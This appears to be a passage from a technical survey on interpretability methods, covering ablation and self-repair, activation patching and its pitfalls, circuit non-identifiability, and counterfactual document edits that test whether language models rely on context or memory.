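self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Repair was usually partial and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes repair exceeded the head's own contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

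Some of this repair came from layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. This made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, though Rushing and Nanda treat that figure as a rough guide. The replacement value mattered here too. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, zero ablation reduced the divisor every time, mean ablation 99% of the time and resample ablation 91%.

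A few MLP neurons that normally opposed a head also opposed it less after its removal. Rushing and Nanda doubted that a single mechanism could explain all of this. They speculated that each layer improves on a running guess, so a later head may do a task that an earlier head left undone. They also warned that ablation can create states that no input would produce, so some apparent repair may be a side effect.

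### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair does have a single explanation: the later components already oppose the ablated one when the model runs normally, and ablation only releases that opposition.

They asked four models whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53 to 57% of the preference for the correct verdict. The researchers then set a core neuron's activation to various values and expressed each value v as a dose:

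dose = 2 × (v − midpoint) / (value on this statement − value on its partner)

The midpoint is the average of the neuron's values on the two statements. Suppose its activation is 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. The midpoint is then 3, and the formula reduces to v − 3. The normal value of 4 is a dose of +1, and the false statement's value of 2 is a dose of −1. Setting the activation to 3 gives a dose of 0, which removes the difference between true and false. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, which is a dose of −3, far beyond the −1 that corresponds to the opposite verdict.

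Zero, mean and resample ablation therefore all fall on one scale, but the experimenter does not choose where. The denominator is small when two statements have similar activations, so the same replacement can be a mild change for one pair and an extreme change for another. This could explain some of the variation in earlier studies of self-repair.

Ahmad and colleagues next measured how much each later unit contributed to the correct verdict at different doses. They found

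E = own + γ × dose

Here E is the unit's contribution, *own* is the part that does not depend on the core, and γ is the strength of its link to the core. If γ is negative, the unit is a counterweight. For example, a unit with own = −0.5 and γ = −1.5 contributes −2 in normal operation, −0.5 at a dose of 0 and +1 at a dose of −1. Someone who compared only the first and last values would conclude that the unit had changed its behavior to restore the answer, although it followed the same rule at every dose.

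A true backup should instead stay at its normal level until the core's signal falls far enough, and then rise. Memory does this in the version of the toy model where it adds 2 only when s is 0, but not in a version where it always adds 2 − 2s. Removing the documents cannot distinguish the two versions, because in both, memory adds nothing at s = 1 and 2 at s = 0. Setting s to 0.5 can, because memory then adds nothing in the first version and 1 in the second.

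Intermediate doses supported the counterweight account. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested it at +0.5 and −0.5. The median error was within 9% of the range of a unit's responses. Of the 81 units that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero: 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the core. Of the other 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold. The strength of the link also correlated with how closely the core's output matched the unit's input weights. On GPT-2's name task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

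This is good evidence that much of the compensation in these models is a standing response, but it comes from a narrow set of tests. The main experiments used one true/false task, measured at a single token, in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers selected units whose weights were linked to words about truth or falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may not hold for other units. They also claim that the response is linear only for doses between −1 and +1, since it levels off beyond −1. Zero ablation can be equivalent to a dose well outside that range, as in the example above, and the formula may not predict how much compensation it causes there. The results also don't rule out true backups in other tasks, such as writing an answer from documents.

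If a small ablation effect arises only because later layers offset part of the component's contribution, it correctly measures what the component adds after that offset, but not how much it contributed before.

### What null and positive results establish

A null result shows only that the answer did not need the item while everything else stayed in place, so the model may still have used it. For documents, researchers can also remove every source that states the same fact, as Yuan and colleagues did, or ask the question without any documents. If the model gives the same answer without any documents, its memory is sufficient, and deleting documents cannot show whether the model used them when it had them.

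In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) measured how serious this limit is. They changed a fact in the retrieved passages and classed an answer as coming from memory if the model kept the original value. They then tested whether deletion could identify those answers. Across six models, leave-one-out scores had an area under the ROC curve of 0.54 to 0.67, where 0.5 is chance. Comparing the model's predictions at the disputed word with and without the context raised the average to 0.79. Abbas and colleagues still consider this too inaccurate to act on, because the comparison measures what the model knew rather than what it used.

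Ablating a component can also leave the output unchanged when the model did use that component. Another component may take over as a backup, a component that was counteracting it may weaken, or a change in normalisation may compensate for the loss. Ablating several components together can reveal a backup, and partially ablating the component at several strengths can distinguish a backup from a counteracting component.

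A positive result is stronger evidence, because removing the item did change the output. But the change may come from the removal itself rather than the loss of the item's information. Deleting a sentence can leave a pronoun with the wrong referent, and zeroing a head can disrupt components unrelated to the question. If an effect on the margin between Berlin and Munich persists under mean and optimal ablation, it is harder to explain as general damage than an effect that appears only under zero ablation.

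Even a real effect from removing a document does not show that the document's claim caused it, because the removal also eliminates the document's length, style and every other fact in it. Testing the claim itself requires editing the claim instead of removing the document.

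## Activation patching

Ablation removes the information in a component, but the replacement value can itself disrupt the model. Activation patching reduces this problem by taking the replacement from a second run of the same model, on a prompt that differs only in the fact under study. For the Berlin question, the second prompt could contain the same three documents with "Munich" instead of "Berlin" in A and B. If copying an activation from one run into the other changes the answer, that activation probably depends on which city the documents name.

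### Three runs of the model

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the standard procedure:

1. **Clean run.** Run the model on the original prompt and store the activation of one component, such as an attention head.
2. **Corrupted run.** Run the model on the partner prompt and record the margin.
3. **Patched run.** Run the model on the partner prompt again, but overwrite that component's activation with the stored one. Later layers then respond to the new value.

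The two prompts should have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one matches a position in the other. The usual score is

recovery = (y patched − y corrupted) / (y clean − y corrupted)

A recovery of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the original margin. Researchers repeat the third run for every component of interest, unless they first use attribution patching to estimate which ones matter.

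In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gives an example of what ablation can miss. Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capitals, each with two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero lowered the margin for the correct answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. This suggested that the model handled the capital in the selected neurons. But patching in their values from other capital questions had almost no effect. Their activations were nearly the same for every question, so zeroing them probably removed a constant signal that the model needs rather than information about a particular city.

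### Noising and denoising

Patching can go in either direction. Denoising copies an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run to test whether this restores the clean run's answer. Noising does the reverse, to test whether the model stops giving that answer. Heimersheim and Nanda describe these as tests of sufficiency and necessity, respectively, and stress that neither result implies the other.

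In the toy model, the Munich prompt (a = b = −1) has a margin of −11, which is 18 below the original margin of 7. If we treat a as the activation that carries document A's claim, the patches have these effects:

| Patch | Margin before | Margin after | Share of the gap of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noising A | 7 | 1 | One third |
| Denoising A | −11 | 1 | Two thirds |
| Noising s | 7 | −11 | All |
| Denoising s | −11 | 7 | All |

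The two results for A differ because of the cap on s. In the clean run, a + b is 2. Noising A lowers it to 0, but s stays at 1 for the first half of that fall. In the corrupted run, a + b is −2, and denoising A raises it to 0 without reaching the cap, so the whole rise affects s. Both figures are correct, because noising measures A's effect alongside a document that gives Berlin, and denoising measures it alongside one that gives Munich.

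The contrast is sharper if the partner documents do not mention the capital at all (a = b = 0). The corrupted margin is then 1, and the effect of each patch depends on how the documents work together:

| Role of document A | Damage from noising A | Recovery from denoising A |
|---|---|---|
| Either document is enough | 0 | 1 |
| The answer needs both | 1 | 0 |
| Only A matters | 1 | 1 |
| A is irrelevant | 0 | 0 |

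Patching in both directions therefore distinguishes a redundant document from an irrelevant one, which leave-one-out cannot do. The same applies to internal components. Heimersheim and Nanda compare redundant components to an OR gate and components that must work together to an AND gate. Circuits are the sets of components responsible for a behaviour. According to *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025), most methods for finding them rely on noising and so cannot fully recover OR gates.

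Patching in either direction misses memory's contribution here, because memory adds 2 to the margin in both the clean and corrupted runs. Patching finds only components that respond to the difference between the prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden in a sentence about which country each leads. This swap can locate components that distinguish the two leaders, but not components that only make the answer a country. Finding the components involved in recall would require a different pair of prompts, such as questions about two countries, with no documents in either.

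### The route from a document to the answer

In the toy model, patching the activation a has the same effect as editing document A, so patching adds information only when researchers apply it to later activations, such as s. Patching s moves the margin by the full amount in both directions, which shows that the documents' whole effect passes through s. No input edit could show this.

Components other than s may also matter, even if copying s restores the answer. A late component in the clean run has already received clean information from every earlier one, so copying its activation can restore the answer without copying theirs. Heimersheim and Nanda describe denoising as finding a cross-section of the circuit rather than all of it.

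*What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) traced such a route in two models. The prompt states the name of the user's dog and later asks for it, and the model completes "Your dog's name is". Patching the position where the prompt states the name recovered the whole change in the answer, up to the late layers. Patching the subject of the question recovered none of it, whereas recall from parametric memory typically happens at the subject's position. The position where a patch restores the answer can therefore help show whether the answer came from the prompt or from memory.

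It is only a clue, however. When the researchers blocked the end of the prompt from attending directly to the stated name, the model lost at most 59% of the benefit of having the name in the prompt. The rest of the benefit came through other positions.

Path patching tests such connections one at a time. It changes only what one chosen later component receives from the patched component, whereas an ordinary patch affects everything after that component. Suppose that patching head 1 and patching head 2 both change the answer. Head 1's information may reach the output only through head 2, or head 1 may write to the output directly while head 2 amplifies it. Ordinary patching shows the same effects in both cases, but patching only the direct path from head 1 to the output changes the answer only in the second case.

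### Choices that change the result

An older way to corrupt a prompt is to add random noise to the vectors of its key words. Zhang and Nanda compared this with replacing the words, using GPT-2 XL and 145 pairs of factual prompts. With noise, the effect of restoring the MLPs peaked clearly around layer 16, which suggested that recall happened there. The peak was much less visible with replacement, where it was only a half to a fifth as high.

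The name task suggests why. In GPT-2 small, certain heads copy the correct name to the end of the sentence, giving it an average attention weight of 0.58 on clean prompts. Replacing a name makes these heads attend to the other name, so they keep working normally. Noise splits their attention between the two names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the earlier heads that direct their attention recovered the whole margin after replacement, but only 49% of it after noise. Noise had apparently disrupted the mechanism as well as removing the information. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement where possible, but they do not dismiss every result from noise. On some arithmetic tasks, noise gave weaker peaks than replacement.

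The results also depend on which word is changed. Changing the repeated name in these sentences revealed at most one of the three main copying heads, while changing the names in the first clause revealed all three with almost every technique. Similarly, changing the city in document A alone, in document B alone or in both would trace different information.

The choice of metric can hide components that work against the answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's tests, the probability of the correct name in the corrupted run was only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Using probability, they missed one of two heads known to oppose the correct name, but they found both using the margin. The margin, however, can make a tiny effect look large. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) points out that lowering the probability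 of one of two answers from 0.505 to 0.5025 cuts the margin by about half without changing what the model writes.

Researchers also choose how many components to patch together. For recall in GPT-2 XL, patching three, five or ten neighbouring MLPs at once produced peak effects 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the effects of patching each one separately. Such a result applies to the whole group of layers and does not show that the middle layer is responsible for the effect.

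### Heads that carry evidence counts

*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) combines patching and ablation to study how a model responds to the amount of evidence on each side. In its design, called controlled evidence aggregation, each prompt contains 200 symbols, a mixture of B and C, followed by 50 copies of A. The researchers measure the margin between two possible next words, such as "various" and "successful", neither of which is correct. They focus on the count effect, which is how far this margin moves when the prompt has 150 Bs and 50 Cs instead of 50 Bs and 150 Cs.

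They then searched Pythia-410M, which has 384 attention heads, for small sets of heads that pass two tests at the last position of the prompt. Setting the heads' outputs to zero should remove the count effect, and replacing them with their average outputs from the other count should reproduce it, in both directions. The second test guards against selecting heads whose removal merely disrupts the model. They added one head at a time, up to 12, and scored each set as a whole.

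| Order of the symbols | Heads selected | Count effect removed by ablation | Match to the count effect after patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | 1 | 90.6% | 97.4% |
| All Cs first | 12 | 65.5% | 75.9% |
| Alternating | 3 | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Random | About 7 | 86.6% | 82.3% |

Random sets of the same size from the same layers removed only 2 to 7%. The selected heads also affected comparisons between counts that the search had not used. But one head was enough for one order and 12 were not quite enough for another, so no single small set of heads counts evidence in general.

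To test whether the heads matter for ordinary language, Li and colleagues wrote sets of 16 short reports about which of two states something was in. "The item is open" and "the item is not closed" both support the same state, and the researchers balanced the wording so that counting "open" and "closed" could not give the answer. The model had to say whether more reports supported one state than the other, and was right 77% of the time. Ablating eight heads selected using only symbol prompts with yes/no answers lowered its accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random sets of heads. Ablating eight heads selected using the reports lowered it by 15.2 points.

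This is good evidence that some of the same heads influence both tasks, but weaker evidence that those heads weigh the reports, because they might only help to write "yes" or "no". In the symbol task, intervening on the selected heads at the positions of the symbols, instead of at the end of the prompt, had almost no effect. The heads may therefore carry a result that other components have already computed. The heads' influence also depended on the answer words. When 256 pairs of answer words were tried without selecting new heads, only 6% of the tests met the researchers' thresholds for both removal and recovery.

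### The subspace illusion

A head or MLP can carry several kinds of information at once, so researchers sometimes patch only one direction within its activation. They compute how far each run's activation extends along that direction, then replace the value in one run with the value from the other. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this can change the answer through a route that the model did not use in the original run.

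Their example is a network that copies a number x to its output by way of three internal numbers:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The network passes x to the output through h₃. It also writes x to h₁, but h₁ doesn't affect the output. Changing h₂ would change the output, but h₂ is always 0. Makelov and colleagues call h₁ disconnected and h₂ dormant.

Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in information from a run on 5. The activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching h₁ alone leaves the output at 1, and so does patching h₂ alone. But now patch the diagonal direction that combines them, (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two runs differ by 4/√2 along this direction, so the patch adds

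(4/√2) × (1, 1, 0)/√2 = (2, 2, 0)

The patched activation is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. The patch works perfectly even though it leaves h₃ unchanged. The difference in h₁ changes h₂ to 2, a value that no input produces.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 on the name task. Patching the whole of one MLP layer slightly strengthened the correct answer, so the layer did not seem to carry the relevant information. But when they searched for the most effective direction within that layer, they found one that cut the correct name's margin over the wrong one by 46.7%. After they removed the part of this direction that the layer's output weights ignore, the effect fell to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect under the same check, falling only from 140.7% to 127.5%. An effect above 100% means that the patched model favors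 the wrong name on average. Makelov and colleagues expect misleading directions to be common in MLPs, because the output weights of this layer ignore at least three quarters of the dimensions of its internal activations.

Wu and colleagues, some of whom developed the search method, object to the word "illusion". They argue that information in a network is often spread over many neurons and naturally varies along directions that don't affect the output of the next weights, so the check can reject a good explanation. In the small network, they apply the check to h₃, the route that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine, and only 20% of the effect remains.

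We get the 20% only if we leave the vector shortened after removing the ignored part. If we scale it back to length 1, as in a normal patch along a direction, the full effect returns. Rescaling also restores the full effect of the misleading direction, so the check does not distinguish the two directions in this network, with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial here, since rotating the three coordinates can give the misleading direction the role of h₃. In GPT-2, a similar change of coordinates would have to mix an MLP's activations with the residual stream, which they find a less natural description of the model.

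The reply by Wu and colleagues is stronger when it criticizes the experiments. The misleading direction in GPT-2 changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they call a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components usually share a task, so moving the margin halfway is significant even if the name stays the same. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that a direction should work on examples it was not fitted to.

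The two groups largely agree about what happens in GPT-2. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they also found the information about the names in the residual stream and hardly any in the MLPs. The groups disagree mainly about what a successful patch should establish. A patch that opens a new route may not matter if the aim is to control the model, but it can't show what the original answer relied on, because the original run never used that route. When patching one direction inside a component has an effect but patching the whole component has none, the patch may have opened a new route.

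Another precaution is to choose the directions without looking at the output. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) divides the activations into parts that are as independent of each other as possible, and uses patching only to test the result. In models with 2 billion parameters, this method found separate parts that mediate knowledge from the context and knowledge stored in the parameters. Because the method does not select parts for their effect on the answer, it is less likely to pick out combinations such as h₁ and h₂.

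### Many circuits that pass the same tests

Even when a patch uses a normal route, other explanations may fit the results equally well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data allow only one value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable. They trained a tiny network to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, then checked every possible circuit inside it. They found 85 circuits that each did the task perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit had 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates.

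They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places where the network might implement them. They found 159 ways to match an algorithm to the network's activations so that every patch had exactly the predicted effect, including some for each algorithm. When the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks reduced the number, but the reduction levelled off after about four tasks.

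These networks are far smaller than language models, but later work has found the problem in larger networks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally different circuits with the same function in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that the circuits from its different analyses were not functionally interchangeable. This is more worrying for oversight because the choice of analysis could change what an explanation implies about the model.

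Yavuz tested every subset of small groups of neurons in three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models answered two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then to the answer, Scar. Yavuz patched 12 neurons with their values from the simpler question about the main character. This made the models favour the intermediate answer (Simba in this example) in 28 of 32 cases, while patching random neurons never did. In 17 of those 28 cases, two groups with no neurons in common could each produce the change. Such alternatives were rarer when the model was more confident, though Yavuz chose the confidence cut-off after seeing some of the results.

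In a control, patching in values from an unrelated two-step question typically reduced the margin by 85 to 92%. Part of the original effect therefore came from general disruption rather than from information about Simba.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, summarise the problem as "validation is not identification". A patch that changes the output validates a proposed explanation, but the result supports that explanation over its rivals only under further assumptions. They list three for activation patching: the chosen components include all the causal routes, the patch does not activate a dormant route, and the metric measures the behaviour in question. The small network above breaks the second assumption but still passes a patching test along the diagonal direction. None of the ten interpretability papers they examined had a section that set out such assumptions. They report the same for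 a further audit of 30 papers, but that audit covered only abstracts and basic details, so it cannot show whether the assumptions appeared elsewhere in the papers, though their argument does not depend on these counts.

### What a claim of influence requires

The lack of a unique circuit matters for some claims but not others. Méloux and colleagues note that an explanation may only need to predict or control behaviour, in which case several can be acceptable. Their 85 circuits take different routes inside the network, but each computes the correct output, so in all of them the output depends on both inputs. Similarly, two researchers could propose different circuits for the Berlin prompt and still agree that the answer depended on what the documents stated.

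A claim that a particular component influenced the answer requires more evidence. Replacing the component's value with one from a matched run must change the margin, and by more than a value from an unrelated run does. The patch's effect must also not depend on a dormant route. The claim does not require a unique circuit, since other components may also have influenced the answer. Li and colleagues make this kind of claim about their heads, and state that a small set need not be the only one or the smallest.

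Claims about the whole route need stronger tests. Other routes matter if a developer wants to show that an answer came only through the documents, or to block a false document's influence by disabling one head. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend corrupting everything outside the proposed circuit at once and checking that the behaviour survives, using prompts that vary all the relevant information. If it survives, the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour, but a redundant route could still exist outside it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends more targeted interventions when several routes could each produce the behaviour. Here, that means also corrupting only the proposed circuit and checking whether the answer survives, which would show that there is another route.

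## Counterfactual edits to the input

A counterfactual edit changes only the text that the model reads, so it tests the model as a whole and, unlike activation patching, doesn't require access to the model's internals. If everything else stays the same, a consistent change in the answers must come from the edit.

### Running the experiment

The experiment has four steps:

1. Choose an edit that changes the claim under study and as little else as possible.
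2. Keep the question, the instructions, the order of the documents and the sampling settings the same.
3. Run the model several times on each version.
4. Compare the answers.

Two numbers summarise the results over n prompts:

flip rate = number of prompts whose answer changes / n

average shift = sum of (original margin − edited margin) / n

In the toy model, deleting document A produces a shift of 0. Changing the answer in A to Munich produces a shift of 6, but the model's most probable answer is still Berlin. Changing it in both documents produces a shift of 18, and the model's answer becomes Munich. The shift therefore captures an effect of changing A alone that the flip rate misses.

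Deployed models usually sample their answers, which adds noise. At a margin of 1, the toy model answers "Berlin" 73% of the time, so two runs on the same prompt disagree 39% of the time (2 × 0.73 × 0.27). An experimenter who ran each version once could mistake such a disagreement for an effect of the edit. Repeated runs of the unedited prompt show how much the answers vary without an edit. Setting the sampling temperature to 0 makes the model pick the most probable token, which removes most of the noise but also hides any shift too small to change the answer.

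The result can also depend on which replacement the experimenter chooses. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini et al., 2026) therefore uses ten versions of each edited document. It calculates uncertainty by resampling whole documents, because answers to questions about the same document are not independent.

### Which edit answers which question

The table applies different edits to the toy model. The margin compares the documents' original answer with its rival.

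| Edit | Example | Margin | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Remove A | 7 | Does the answer need this document? |
| Contradiction | A gives Munich | 1 | Does the answer respond to what the document states? |
| Entity swap | An invented country and capital replace Germany and Berlin throughout | 5 | Can the model answer when memory cannot help? |
| Paraphrase | A states the same fact in other words | 7 | How much does rewording alone change the answer? |
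| Inserted cue | A note mentions that a colleague prefers Munich | Not modelled | Does the answer respond to something other than the evidence? |

Deleting document A gives a different result from making it contradict document B, because B can replace A when A is missing but can only offset A when the two conflict. Entity swaps can also create contradictions. If the experimenter replaces "Berlin" but leaves "Germany", the edited document conflicts with the model's memory. A later section covers inserted cues, the usual way to test whether a model reports what influenced it.

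Some edits change when or why evidence became available. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning*, where an edit can remove a heart scan, delay its result, or change the reason for ordering it while keeping the result the same. They also warn that a changed answer does not show that the original one was wrong. For example, a doctor who no longer has the scan may be right to change the diagnosis.

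### Setting documents against memory

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, developed an automatic way to create conflicts. They took questions that a model answered correctly from a passage and replaced every mention of the answer with another name of the same type. One edited passage states that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. Asked whom the country fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany". They summarised such results as

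memorisation ratio = original answers / (original answers + substitute answers)

The models were versions of T5, an older language model, that the researchers had trained on question-answering datasets. A model trained on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, gave the original answer up to 20% of the time and rarely gave the substitute more than 50% of the time. At exactly 20% and 50%, the ratio would be about 29%, because it ignores answers that match neither name. On questions similar to the training data, the ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the models grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

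This reliance on memory depended on how the models were trained. Longpre and colleagues trained their models with one retrieved passage per question, and the ratio was higher when those passages were less relevant. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) tested a model trained with several passages per question and found ratios below 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on another dataset. When Longpre and colleagues added edited passages to their model's training data, its ratio on the training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%.

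### Fakepedia

When an edit swaps only one name, the rest of the passage still describes the original. To avoid this in Fakepedia, the dataset with the Eiffel Tower in Rome, Monea and colleagues had a language model write a whole paragraph around each falsehood. They started with 5,327 facts that GPT2-XL could complete correctly. For each fact, they chose four false alternatives of the same type to which GPT2-XL gave especially low probability, so that a model could hardly produce them without using the paragraph. After filtering, 6,090 paragraphs remained, and human reviewers judged that 97 of a sample of 100 stated the false fact properly.

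Monea and colleagues also made a two-step version. In one example, the paragraph states that Yahoo makes the software for the Wii U, a games console, and that the iPod Nano has the same manufacturer. A model that uses the text should conclude that Yahoo makes the iPod Nano.

The models were first tested without a paragraph to check that they knew the true facts. Every model chose the true answer over the false one in more than 90% of cases. The table shows how often some of the models chose the paragraph's answer instead, with and without an instruction to rely only on the text. Random choice would score 50%.

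| Model | One step, no instruction | One step, instruction | Two steps, no instruction | Two steps, instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 90% | 92% | 49% | 60% |
| Llama2-7B | 1% | 22% | 0% | 4% |
| Llama2-13B | 70% | 84% | 58% | 82% |
| Llama2-70B | 73% | 90% | 50% | 71% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1% | 28% | 5% | 50% |

Llama2-7B nearly always gave the memorized answer, while the larger Llama2 models usually gave the answer in the text. This is the reverse of the trend in T5, so size alone does not explain these differences.

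Monea and colleagues then looked for internal differences between grounded answers, which followed the text, and ungrounded answers, which did not. In GPT2-XL and Llama2-7B, they replaced the subject's tokens with meaningless ones and restored the original activations one position at a time. For ungrounded answers, restoring the MLP outputs at the subject's last token had a large effect, which fits the evidence that MLPs retrieve facts there. For grounded answers, no single component had a comparably large effect.

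A classifier using 18 of these effects was 92.8% accurate at identifying whether GPT2-XL's answer was grounded, compared with 76.3% for one using only the output probabilities from the normal and corrupted runs. The internal measurements therefore add information, at least when the text and the model's memory disagree. Monea and colleagues caution that the classifier may do worse in other settings. Ordinary documents that agree with the model's memory are one such setting.

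### Newer models

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five newer models on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. When a single false sentence preceded the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99% of the time and GPT-5.5 98%. When the models had already given their own answer earlier in the conversation, these figures fell to 85% and 84%. For the best-known third of the subjects, they fell to 72% and 71%.

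Without a document, GPT-5.5 answered only 62% of these questions correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 52%, so the false sentence often had no correct answer to override. But the models also gave the false sentence's answer for 99% of the best-known subjects. This does not prove that newer models rely on documents more than GPT-4 Turbo did, because Monea and colleagues used longer texts, deliberately unlikely falsehoods and a choice between two answers.

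The instruction had the largest effect on whether models followed the document. In a further test with 100 questions, all five models gave the document's answer when told to use only the document. When Jeripity Venkata instead told them to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed the document 6% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 8%, Llama 4 Maverick 51% and DeepSeek V3 71%.

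A plausible passage can be harder for a model to ignore than an implausible one. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) first checked that a model gave the same answer to several rewordings of a question, then added a passage to the prompt and asked the model to answer from its own knowledge. GPT-5.2 gave its original answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with that answer, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the passage contradicted it plausibly.

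The results also depend on which facts are tested. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models were hardest to persuade about facts that change over time or are in dispute, and that these traits predicted resistance better than the subject's popularity did. In Jeripity Venkata's sample of mostly stable facts, popularity predicted resistance, but the number of revisions to the subject's database entry did not. A rate from any of these tests therefore describes a model given a particular instruction, kind of text and set of facts.

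### Matched controls

An edit can change an answer merely by disturbing the input. To rule this out, researchers can make the same change to a comparable part of the input that is not evidence. *Evidence-RL* (2026) uses this design to audit models that answer questions about images, and rewards them in training for relying on the relevant part. The audit removes the information in a region proposed as evidence, then does the same to three other regions of equal size. For each region, it computes

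drop = ln P(answer | full image) − ln P(answer | image without the region)

score = tanh [(drop for evidence − average drop for controls) / spread of control drops]

The spread is the standard deviation plus a tiny constant, and the tanh function keeps the score between −1 and 1. Suppose removing the evidence causes a drop of 2. If the controls cause drops of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, their average is 1 and their spread is 0.5, so the score is tanh((2 − 1) / 0.5), or about 0.96. If the controls cause drops of 1.5, 2 and 2.5, their average is 2, so the score is 0 even though removing the evidence still causes a drop of 2.

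On 500 counting questions, removing the proposed evidence caused an average drop of 2.57, compared with 0.64 for the controls. But removing the evidence had the larger effect on only 63% of the questions, where chance is about 50%. Some of the misses may have occurred because the proposed regions came from existing object labels and did not always contain the evidence for the question. The audit is therefore more informative about average behaviour than about any single answer.

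Further checks support the average result. Using a random object's region instead of the proposed one lowered the mean score across seven types of task from 0.268 to 0.015. With a blank image, removing the supposed evidence had the larger effect on only 40% of the counting questions.

The main audit in *Evidence-RL* edits the features that the model computes from the image, so it needs access to the model's internals. The paper also reports a version that edits the pixels and doesn't need this access. In small tests on two other models, with 50 counting questions each, editing the evidence had the larger effect in 68% of cases for one model and 78% for the other.

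The same design works for text. An experimenter who changes "Berlin" to "Munich" in document A could also change a date in A that is unrelated to the question. If both edits shift the margin equally, the shift does not show that the model relied on the claim about the capital. The date is a better control than the recipe because it is in the same document as the claim.

### Where edits can mislead

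**An edit may change several things at once.** Human graders judged 84% of passages fluent after Longpre and colleagues' same-type swaps, compared with 98% of the original passages. Even replacing a name with an alias, such as "Saint Peter" with "Simon Peter", led the model to give some other answer at least 15% of the time. In a sample of 40 such answers, 40% were forms of the correct answer that strict scoring rejected. Harmless edits like these show how many apparent flips come from rewording and scoring.

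An experimenter who adds a paragraph of evidence should compare its effect with that of an irrelevant paragraph of the same length, because irrelevant text can also change a model's answers. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted about 128 tokens of text about plant cells between a false statement about a capital and the question. The share of answers that followed the false statement rose from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B, but fell by up to 28 percentage points in Qwen3 models and 39 in Ministral-3 models.

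A false document creates a conflict that the original prompt lacked, so a model's use of the false document does not show that it used the true one in the original prompt.

Tighidet and colleagues avoided the conflict by replacing all the names, dates and numbers in 100 Wikipedia excerpts with fictitious ones. They used rules to keep the documents coherent, for example by requiring the numbers of dead and injured to add up to the total. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 95.7% of the questions correctly with the real documents and 92.3% with the fictitious ones, so familiarity helped slightly. Accuracy was lowest when only about half of the details were fictitious, which suggests that mixing familiar and false information itself causes errors. On reasoning questions about the fictitious documents, only 1.0 to 3.2% of the models' wrong answers repeated the real-world answer.

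*Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) describes a smaller edit, in which two copies of a document differ in one fact and each gives a different invented value for it. The model's memory may conflict with both values but gives no reason to favour either, so a consistent difference between the answers must come from the document. These designs show that a model can use a document when memory cannot supply the answer, but not that it did so in the original prompt, where the answer could have come from memory.

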